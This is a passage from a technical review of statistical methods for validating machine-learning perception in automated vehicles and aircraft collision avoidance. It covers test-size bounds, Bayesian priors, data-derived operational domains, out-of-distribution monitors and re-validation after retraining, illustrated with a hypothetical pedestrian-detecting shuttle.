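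*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses the same calculation to find how far an automated vehicle has to drive without hazardous behaviour. It adds that developers must separately argue that the test covers the relevant hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, for example through the choice of route. Under its method, developers also may not extend a failed test. Suppose the shuttle's developers see one failure in 30,000 encounters and extend the test to 47,400, the number at which one failure would have been acceptable if they had planned for it. If such extensions were allowed, a detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

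The limit applies to the average over all conditions. If 1% of encounters happen in snow, a test of 30,000 encounters includes about 300 in snow. With no failures among them, the upper limit for snow is 1%, which is 100 times the overall limit. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 for snow alone, the developers need 30,000 encounters in snow, or about 3 million across all conditions. If the shuttle meets 2,000 pedestrians a day, the overall test takes 15 days and the snow test takes about four years. Weather records can identify the snowy days, which reduces the amount of labelling but not the amount of driving.

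### What counts as one demand

If a detector misses someone in a dark poncho in one video frame, it will probably miss them in the next. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, but these provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent tests would.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model of test results in which each outcome can depend on the one before. Let x be the failure rate and λ the probability that another failure follows a failure. The probability of n successes in a row is

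(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, the outcomes are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ), and for small x the n tests are equivalent to only about n(1 − λ) independent ones. If the shuttle's detector typically misses a person for five seconds (150 frames) at a time, then 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent tests, and the upper limit is 1.5% instead of 0.01%.

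In the extreme case where λ is 1, the system either fails every test or passes every test. A system with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a perfect record, however many tests the developers run.

Counting pedestrian encounters instead of frames removes most of the dependence between samples, but encounters on the same wet night still share the same puddles and windscreen smear. Fifteen days of testing in June could supply 30,000 encounters but none in snow. Developers therefore have to spread the test over different days and seasons, and the number of days may matter more than the number of encounters.

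In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They treat each decision by the monitor, rather than each camera image, as one demand. They count only decisions made with one software version in a narrow set of conditions, such as a dry day at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. They acknowledge that even these decisions are at best approximately independent. In their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and fails to intervene when it should twice. The measured rate of missed interventions is therefore 1 in 25,000, but the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1 in 8,000, if the decisions are independent.

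Analysts also have to determine which of the monitor's decisions were right. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, the events that follow usually show whether it should have intervened. If it brakes, it changes those events, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, using a model of how other road users behave. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about the labels out of their calculations, but it can be significant. If the shuttle's labellers overlook half of the people the detector misses, because dark figures are hard for both to detect, a record without failures supports a limit no tighter than 6/n.

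Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records how many failures occurred, but not which were false alarms and which were misses, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

### Adding evidence from development

The required mileage is much larger when the failure is a fatal crash. In the United States, human drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its vehicle's fatality rate is no higher. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, examine how far evidence gathered before road testing could reduce this mileage.

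Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution for a failure rate this small. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most ε". It considers every prior consistent with that statement and takes the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

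For a test without failures, the worst prior assigns the assessor's confidence θ to a rate of exactly ε and the rest to a rate just above the claimed limit p. The two possibilities are then as close together as the statement allows, so the test is least able to distinguish them. After n demands, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues set ε to one hundredth of the human fatality rate. The table also gives results from the formula for the shuttle, with a claimed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters and an ε of 1 in a million. The 50% row is an additional calculation for both cases.

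| Confidence before the test | Miles without a fatality | Shuttle encounters without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 50% | 273 million | 29,700 |
| 10% | 476 million | 51,900 |
| None stated (3/n rule) | 275 million | 30,000 |

Strong prior evidence reduces the test to a quarter of its length, but an assessor who starts with 50% confidence saves almost nothing. After a failure, the method also requires much more testing than an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. To support a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under the ordinary calculation.

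*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) draws its prior evidence for a neural network from development. This evidence may include bounds on the generalisation error and formal proofs that small changes to the network's input don't change its output. An assessor can express it as confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, as an upper bound on the expected failure rate, or as a probability that the system never fails. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that the last form suits learned models, because their failures are too easy to find.

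Another weakness of most evidence from development is that it depends on Premise 3. If the shuttle's developers are 90% confident because the detector did well on their internal test set, that value of θ relies on the set representing the street. A reviewer who notices that the test set contains no snow might lower θ from 90% to 50%, which would make the required road test four times as long. Evidence about a separate safety system may be a better basis for θ. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a simple subsystem that brings the vehicle to a safe stop without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

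The 2020 framework for neural networks describes the effect of dependence between demands as probably negligible when failures are rare or absent, but calls for more research. Two years later, Salako and Zhao found that the effect can be large. If an assessor is 5% confident that successive results are positively correlated, the assessor's conservative confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. This is because, after enough successes, the worst-case explanation becomes that the tests were too easy or the labels wrong, rather than that the system is reliable. Doubts about negative correlation had no visible effect.

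### Moving to another city or season

A developer who has tested a vehicle in one city will want to use the results in the next. Zhao and colleagues add to their calculation the assessor's confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe in city B as in city A. Suppose the vehicle has driven 69 million miles in A without a fatality, just enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that it is at least as safe in B, it needs no further test miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles in B, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

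The last figure is more than twice the distance that was sufficient in A, because the assessor had direct evidence from development for A but has only the comparison between the cities for B. Driving much further in A can even make matters worse. An extremely good record there may suggest that A is unusually safe, which makes the doubt about B more important.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), applies the approach to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer in the same city. The claim is that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. They conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

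The saving is small, and some of the published confidence values look too high. For 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, the paper gives a worst-case confidence of about 0.899, but a prior can meet all the stated constraints and give 0.847. With that prior, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, so the saving is still of the same order of magnitude.

The 90% is a judgement, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify by the share of adverse scenarios (14% in winter and 9% in summer in their example). A lower share supports the judgement only if the list of adverse scenarios includes whatever makes this detector fail. They plan to connect the 90% to a measure of how well a set of scenarios represents operation.

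### Building a failure rate from small regions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, propose a model that could supply the missing prior evidence for a classifier. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, develop it further. The model divides all possible inputs into small cells and calculates

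λ = Σ_i Op_i · λ_i,

where Op_i is the probability that the next input in operation falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. (Here λ is a failure rate, unlike in the formula for dependent tests.) The demonstration uses points on a square, each belonging to one of two classes.

1. The engineers make the cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest points from different classes are 0.004013 apart, so they choose a cell width of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 cells.
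2. They estimate each cell's operational probability by placing a smooth bump on every recorded data point and adding the bumps together. This step needs no labels.
3. They generate random points in each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. In a cell without labelled data, they take the classifier's own majority answer as correct. If a cell contains labelled points from both classes, they assume that the classifier always fails there.
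4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products and calculate an upper confidence limit from the uncertainty in both.

The second step assumes that the recorded data are a sample of operational data. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, because developers often balance their training data. They suggest reweighting the data or using unlabelled recordings from similar products. Unlabelled images from the route are fairly cheap, which could give this approach an advantage over a fully labelled road test.

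The third step can hide important failures. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell with no labelled data, the majority vote treats that answer as correct, and the cell's estimated failure rate is zero. Dong and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that people may have to label such regions.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues also tried the model on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object).

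| Data | Error on the test set | Estimated failure rate in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.4% |

The estimated error for the image classifiers is higher than their test error because the estimate also covers slightly altered copies of the images. For the points, the estimate is just over a quarter of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's robustness to small changes. But if the test points are a random sample from operation, the test error already estimates the same quantity, so the lower figure needs more justification. The published upper limit for the points, 0.4899%, also seems too low. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the formula requires the square root of the variance, which would give about 0.88%.

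Images have too many dimensions to divide into cells directly. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each were divided into only two ranges, the number of cells would have 925 digits. The first version of the model therefore compresses the images to a few features and examines only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. It gives no confidence limit for either. Assuming that the classifier always fails in the cells left out would be cautious, but if those cells make up 1% of operation, this adds a percentage point to the estimated failure rate, which is then too high to show that a target of 1 in 10,000 has been met.

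Dong and colleagues instead draw a random sample of small regions around recorded images and weight the results by operational probability. This gives a confidence limit, but the limit ignores uncertainty in the operational probabilities. They applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that recognises objects such as pipes and oil barrels, after removing all images with more than one kind of object. A test of a city-centre shuttle couldn't exclude crowded scenes in this way. They also tested a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training its network to resist small image changes lowered its detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss may outweigh the gain in robustness.

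They list several open problems for images, including how to learn the operational profile from sparse data, how to find the correct label for an unlabelled region, and how natural variation is distributed within a region. The model also covers classification but not whether a pedestrian detector locates a person accurately, in time, and keeps track of them.

### Failures that are rare one by one

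A road test puts an upper bound on the total failure rate, including failures in situations nobody has listed. Reducing that rate is harder if the failures come from a heavy tail of rare situations.

Suppose the shuttle's detector fails in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If one recurring situation causes all the failures, a test of 30,000 encounters has a 95% chance of revealing it, and one repair solves the problem. Suppose instead that the failures come from 10,000 different situations, each of which occurs once in 100 million encounters. In a million encounters, the developers would see about 100 failures, and repairing every one perfectly would reduce the failure rate by only about 1%. Halving the rate would take about 69 million encounters, and reducing it by 90% would take about 230 million. Each repair also produces a new version of the detector, which may have new faults.

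Shadow running provides more encounters at little risk. Developers install the detector in vehicles that people drive and record its output without letting it control anything. A bus company with 100 vehicles could collect as many encounters in two weeks as one shuttle does in four years. The detector's mistakes don't affect the traffic, so later images often show whether a distant shape was a person.

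The additional assumption is that the camera sees the same kinds of scene whoever is driving. A careful driver slows down before a crowded crossing and keeps away from parked vans. An automated shuttle that does neither will see pedestrians at different distances and with less warning. The template by Salay and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring test frames recorded while the automated system is driving. The choice of images to label can also bias the result. If the developers label only the moments when the driver braked and the detector reported nothing, they will overlook every missed pedestrian for whom the driver didn't need to brake.

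Targeted collection reduces the number of encounters needed for a known condition. The developers can take the shuttle to a snowier city instead of waiting for 3 million encounters to include 30,000 in snow. They can combine the results for each condition by importance weighting if they know how often it snows on their own route. They also have to assume that encounters in snow are similar in both places, although people in the snowier city may wear different clothes and walk on better-cleared pavements.

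Simulation can produce almost any number of dangerous situations. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Engineers can also make rare events more frequent in a simulation and correct for this afterwards, but Salako and Muhammad point out that such methods typically depend on validated models or very detailed data. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* calls for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing, estimating the remaining risk and making claims about how realistic a simulator is.

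Simulated camera images have to cause the detector to make the same mistakes it makes on the street, which is a stronger requirement than looking realistic to people. Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if its realism is justifiable, it covers enough scenarios and some real-world testing supports it. The shuttle's developers could recreate 1,000 recorded encounters in the simulator and check whether the detector misses the same people in both versions. Agreement would support using simulated encounters in similar conditions, but it would provide little evidence about snow if all the recordings came from dry or rainy days.

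## Can the domain be restricted to what the data cover, and the limit enforced?

If the shuttle's developers have no images of snow, they can keep the shuttle in its depot when it snows. They then don't have to show that the detector works in snow, but they must know which conditions their data cover, notice in time when the shuttle is about to leave those conditions, and give it a safe way to respond. As with the two domains in aviation, this restriction makes premise 3 true by choice and moves most of the difficulty to premise 4.

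### A domain small enough to check completely

The strategy works if and only if developers can list every input the network will receive. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this for VerticalCAS and HCAS, the experimental collision-avoidance systems from the coverage tests described earlier.

For these systems, engineers already have a table of correct answers. It lists the best advice for each combination of distance, angle, speed and time, calculated from a mathematical model of how encounters develop. The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer has about 512 MB, so engineers train neural networks to reproduce it in less space. They then run the networks on every entry and store the correct answer for each one the networks get wrong in a small exception table. In flight, the software rounds the situation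 to the nearest listed state and looks it up in the exception table. It uses the network's output only if there is no entry.

| | HCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| States in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Correct without the exception table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The exception tables therefore hold roughly 7,500 and 814,000 states. Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same data. This would normally be worthless as evidence, but here it is complete evidence because rounding ensures that the network never receives any other input. The gap between development error and operational error, which EASA wants bounded, is zero by construction. A badly trained network would be just as correct as a good one but would need a larger exception table.

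The system is guaranteed to agree with the original table at the rounded state. HCAS lists times to closest approach of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds, so the software treats an encounter 50 seconds away as 40 or 60 seconds away. Other researchers, working on an earlier version, proved agreement over whole regions between the listed states, but only for a time of zero and one fixed pair of speeds. HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the aviation standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range would be about four orders of magnitude larger per network. Premise 3 holds perfectly in this example, but premise 4 has no more support than before.

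The method cannot be used on camera images for two reasons. First, there are too many possible images. Even for photographs as small as those in CIFAR10, the number has about 7,400 digits. Second, even with unlimited computing power, the method would need a table of correct answers for images, which nobody has. A program that could supply one would already be a perfect pedestrian detector.

### Drawing the domain around the data

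Developers who can't check every input can still try to mark out the region where they have data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, from the same group at the German Aerospace Center, does this with a kernel-based ODD for conditions that can be written as numbers.

Each recorded situation becomes an anchor point. It gives any new situation x an affinity between 0 and 1, which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls with distance:

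α_i(x) = exp(−½ · Σ_k (x_k − a_ik)² / v_ik).

Here a_ik is the value of condition k at anchor i, and v_ik is the square of the width over which the anchor has influence. The affinities combine as

α(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − α_i(x)),

and x belongs to the ODD if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. If each affinity were the probability that one anchor independently vouches for x, α(x) would be the probability that at least one of them does.

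Suppose the shuttle's developers describe the weather only by rainfall, have records at 1 and 2 mm per hour, and use a width of 1 mm and a threshold of 0.9. At 1.5 mm, each record gives an affinity of 0.88. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they give 0.986, so the situation is inside the ODD. The combined affinity is 0.66 at 3 mm and 0.14 at 4 mm, so both are outside. Because the combined affinity falls gradually, the shuttle could slow down when rainfall reaches 2.5 mm and stop before it reaches 3 mm.

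The method sets the widths from the gaps between neighbouring anchors. Anchors in well-covered areas get widths large enough to bridge the gaps, and isolated ones get much narrower widths, so a stray record adds little to the region. Before setting the widths, the method removes repeated records, so a thousand identical dry afternoons count as one. The region therefore shows where data exist but not how often each condition occurs.

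Developers may also have examples that must stay outside the domain. The algorithm then narrows the most influential anchors until the affinity at each of these examples falls below a limit. This succeeded in all 72 configurations tested and excluded at most 5% of the other points that had been inside the domain. It does not protect against dangerous conditions that the developers' examples leave out.

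Tests on artificial domains with known boundaries show why the shape of the region matters. The simplest alternative to the new method's kernel region is the convex hull, which fills in everything between the data points. With 1,000 anchors on a domain made of two separate discs, the kernel region's overlap with the true domain was 86%, compared with 49% for the hull. On a ring, the hull did slightly better, 89.8% against 89.2%, because the hole is small. But the hull still accepts the whole hole, which would be serious if the hole were dangerous. Ordinary kernel density estimation, a much older technique, ranked points slightly better than the new method on all four two-dimensional shapes. The new method's advantage is that it produces a reproducible region with documented settings, which an assessor can examine.

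The choice of threshold became critical with more dimensions. In a five-dimensional test, a threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain. The useful thresholds were very close to 1, which nobody could have guessed in advance.

The aviation test used 622,110 recorded states as anchors for VerticalCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. For VerticalCAS, the researchers also removed all data from one dangerous region, where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull accepted 55% of new points from that region, and the kernel method accepted 4.2%. A smaller version of the kernel method, with 20,000 anchors and the removed points as counterexamples, accepted 0.55%.

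These methods all use only a few chosen parameters. Glare on a smeared windscreen doesn't change the rainfall, the hour or the light level, so the shuttle's affinity on a wet night would be the same with or without glare. Adding a glare parameter would help only if the shuttle could measure glare while driving.

### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

The method sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The developers hold out some in-domain records, calculate their affinities and sort them. If they hold out 999 records and accept a 5% chance of wrongly excluding a new in-domain record, they use the 50th lowest affinity as the threshold. A new record from the same source as the held-out records is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most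 50 in 1,000.

In repeated synthetic tests with tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, the rates of wrongful exclusion were close to those values. The calibrated thresholds also excluded 94% to nearly 100% of outside points, even in five dimensions.

The condition that the new record "comes from the same source" is called exchangeability, and it is a form of the assumption that the restriction was meant to remove. In the aviation results, with a tolerance of 10%, more than 99% of the accepted samples lay inside the known ODD, but the region excluded 41% of the samples inside that ODD for VerticalCAS and 54% for HCAS. This did not violate the guarantee, because the guarantee assumes exchangeability and the researchers had drawn these samples differently from the recorded flights. They drew half of them evenly across a slightly enlarged range, and the flights had never visited large parts of that range.

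If the shuttle's developers calibrate in summer, they should therefore expect a larger share of exclusions in November than the guarantee allows. That error is cautious as long as the change shows up in a parameter the method uses. If it doesn't, the affinity stays high and the shuttle keeps driving. The guarantee limits only how often the region excludes good conditions, not how often it admits bad ones. The paper did not test what happens when the distribution shifts between development and operation.

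### Monitoring conditions and monitoring images

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the written limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, design one for a self-parking car. They start from hazards, such as a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace them back to conditions the car can measure. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and fog has five grades, from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60 metres. While the car drives, its sensors supply a value for each condition, and a probabilistic model uses these values to estimate how far to trust the object detector.

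A reviewer can read and dispute such limits, which is valuable, but they are less convincing when an algorithm learns them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs with decision trees trained on simulated drives. In certain light, one resulting rule puts the car outside its ODD above 43.79 km/h, but another puts it back inside above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. In heavier rain, two other rules put the car inside its ODD when visibility is poor and outside it when visibility is good, assuming "fog" in these rules has the same unit as in the table of limits. These rules look like accidents of the simulated drives, so an engineer would have to check the rules before a vehicle enforced them.

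An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor instead examines the images, or the network's internal response to them, and raises an alarm when they differ from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use traffic signs to show why a vehicle needs more than one check. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a European sign that the data do cover. A monitor that only checks that the car is in Europe would miss both European cases, and an OOD monitor may also miss the second because the sign resembles the training data. For such cases, Dario and colleagues add a monitor that checks the model's behaviour for evidence of error, such as an object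 that vanishes between two frames.

The results of several checks can be combined in an uncertainty wrapper, a layer of software around a finished network. For inputs within the intended scope, the wrapper groups test results by quality factors such as rain or blur and assigns each group a cautious upper limit on the error rate. It estimates separately how likely the current input is to be within that scope at all. If it counts every answer outside the scope as wrong, the two parts combine as

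u = 1 − (1 − u_in) · s,

where u_in is the error limit within the scope and s is the probability of being in it. Suppose the shuttle's limit for wet nights is 8% and the wrapper is 90% sure that the situation is in scope. The total uncertainty is then 1 − 0.92 × 0.9, or about 17%.

Keeping scope compliance separate prevents the common mistake of applying an error limit outside the conditions it was tested for. An 8% limit from tests in a rainy city does not apply in a snowstorm, however many images the developers tested. But u_in is still reliable only if the test data represent the scope, and s only if someone chose the right signs that the vehicle has left it. A wrapper that checks only the date and the vehicle's position could report s = 1 throughout the glare.

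### Detecting unfamiliar objects on roads

An OOD detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the network's lack of confidence in its most probable answer. Others measure how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training images, or how badly a second network reconstructs the image. Dario and colleagues note that researchers designed most of these methods for classifying whole images and that few exist for detecting objects within them.

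Work on driving data usually scores individual pixels. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results on five public benchmarks with animals, unusual vehicles, and boxes or debris on the road. To train the detector, the researchers cut objects out of a general photo collection and pasted them at random places in Cityscapes street scenes. A common measure is the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when it finds 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A share of 5% would be about 100,000 pixels in an image of two million. The measure doesn't distinguish scattered pixels from pixels that form a shape in the car's lane, but whether the car brakes depends on that difference.

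Lidar has a similar problem. The method in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats in alleys and on rural roads. Two older methods used for comparison also flagged tree trunks in forests, false alarms that the new method avoided in the published examples.

These benchmarks contain unusual objects in otherwise clear scenes. A good result on them is useful evidence about debris, but much weaker evidence about glare, a new camera or an ordinary pedestrian in a snowstorm, where no single object is unusual.

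There are also theoretical limits to what a detector can learn. It learns from familiar examples, sometimes with a few artificial unfamiliar ones, and then has to recognise any other unfamiliar input. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) identify a condition that must hold for a method to get close to the best possible detector with enough data, and prove that in several settings no such method exists. As an extreme example of the difficulty, if a person in a grey costume and a litter bin can produce the same image, no detector that sees only the image can call one unfamiliar and the other familiar.

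Fang and colleagues add that some conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several negative results become positive under a weaker form of learnability. The strict form requires one amount of data that is enough in every case, while the weaker form lets the amount depend on the case. They also provide algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. This only partly helps a safety argument, because developers who don't know which case they are in don't know how much data is enough.

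### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a monitor by how well it catches the network's errors, rather than by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

They illustrate this by brightening small photographs in steps. The network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% after the first step, then 55.2% and 37.9% after the next two. These figures don't show where "out of distribution" begins. Suppose it begins at the first step, and a perfect OOD monitor receives 100 originals and 100 photographs brightened by one step. It accepts all the originals and rejects all the brightened ones. It catches about 20 errors, but it also discards 80 correct answers and lets about 6 errors through, even though its score for OOD detection is 100%.

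Guérin and colleagues then compared six monitors in 54 scenarios, with unfamiliar classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. They found that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety and didn't identify the monitor best at catching errors. Monitors improved when the researchers first removed the training images that the network got wrong, since a monitor that learns to accept those images learns to accept errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also points out that such images are common.

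The argument is convincing as a rule for evaluation, but developers still need representative data, because they can count a monitor's missed errors only on images with correct labels. If a monitor was tested only on rainy images and caught 95% of the errors, its performance in snow is unknown, as is that of the detector it supervises. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, accept the argument but tell developers to test a monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because it may do well on one kind of threat and badly on another.

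### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of the shuttle's inputs are unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of these and 5% of the familiar ones. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. If each input is an encounter with a pedestrian and the shuttle has 2,000 encounters a day, the monitor raises 118 alarms a day, 99 of them false.

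A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones, 86% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 40 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs. The right balance depends on how much disruption or danger an alarm causes. Slowing down 118 times a day may be tolerable for a shuttle at walking pace, but stopping that often in the lane of a busy road is itself dangerous.

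The 95% figure is also a weaker measure of safety than it seems. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 10 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, and the monitor overlooks 5 of the 100. If those 5 are a random selection, they include an average of 0.5 failures. In the worst case all 5 are failures, and half of the dangerous inputs pass without an alarm. This can easily happen if the monitor uses the detector's internal features, because a missed pedestrian may leave no trace in them.

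The shuttle then needs a response that doesn't rely on the output it has just rejected. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish the options by cause. A backup sensor or noise reduction can help when a camera fails, but when the object is of an unknown kind, the same network can't be expected to produce a better output. A laser scanner can compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the braking distance without any learned component. But it can't tell a pedestrian from a moving car, and a vehicle that stopped for everything it sensed would make little progress.

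The response also has to come in time. Requiring an alarm in 15 consecutive frames would suppress some false alarms, but at 30 frames per second it would delay the response by half a second, during which a shuttle at 18 km/h travels 2.5 metres. The late and missing warnings in NHTSA's Tesla investigation show how little time there can be. A limit is easier to enforce when the vehicle or its operator can anticipate reaching it. The aircraft component that may not use its model below sea level can hand over to another function based on altitude alone. The shuttle's operator can read a snow forecast in the morning, but has no such warning of a carnival procession around the next corner.

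### After deployment

The alarm rate can be informative even if most individual alarms are false. With the figures above, the monitor flags 5.9% of inputs. If the share of unfamiliar inputs doubled to 2%, it would flag 6.8%. Over a week with 14,000 independent encounters, chance alone moves the rate by about 0.2 percentage points, so the developers would notice the rise. They would still have to find the cause, since leaves on the trees or a dirty lens could also cause more false alarms.

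Inspecting only flagged images would miss the unfamiliar inputs that the monitor failed to flag. Among the 9,410 inputs without an alarm, 5 are unfamiliar. To have a 95% chance of finding even one such input, people would have to inspect about 5,600 images chosen at random from those that raised no alarm. Few teams would spend their labelling budget this way, but without such a sample they can't know the monitor's detection rate in service.

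Hodge and colleagues want the safety case to include plans for monitoring and updates. The vehicle keeps checking the assumptions made during design and logs violations. The update strategy covers what to do immediately after an alert, how to judge its importance and how to correct the cause. The correction is often to retrain the network, and much of the safety argument then has to be re-examined.

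| Change | What the developers have to argue again |
|---|---|
| The ODD gains a district or a kind of weather | The data cover it, the detector meets its target there, and the monitors and the fallback still work |
| The vehicle gets a new camera or new image processing | The images still resemble those used in training and testing, and the monitor's threshold still fits them |
| The team retrains the detector | It meets its target in every condition, including those where the old version did well, and the monitor catches the new version's errors |
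| The team changes a monitor's threshold | Enough departures still raise an alarm, and the fallback doesn't happen too often |
| New records enter a data-derived ODD | The conditions they add are safe, and a newly calibrated threshold applies |

Guérin and colleagues point out that retraining changes which inputs the network gets wrong, and therefore which monitor is best. Earlier road tests don't count for the new version either, so a team that retrains every month can never finish the shuttle's four-year snow test.

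The approach in the last row of the table can extend the domain to conditions the detector can't handle. If the shuttle drives through sleet without an accident and its developers add the recordings to the kernel-based ODD, sleet becomes part of the domain whether or not the detector works in it. Somebody has to label the pedestrians in those recordings and count how many the detector missed before the new boundary can support a safety argument.

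The equivalent step for the collision-avoidance networks is mechanical. After retraining a network, the engineers run every listed state through it again and rebuild the exception table, which makes the guarantee as complete as before.
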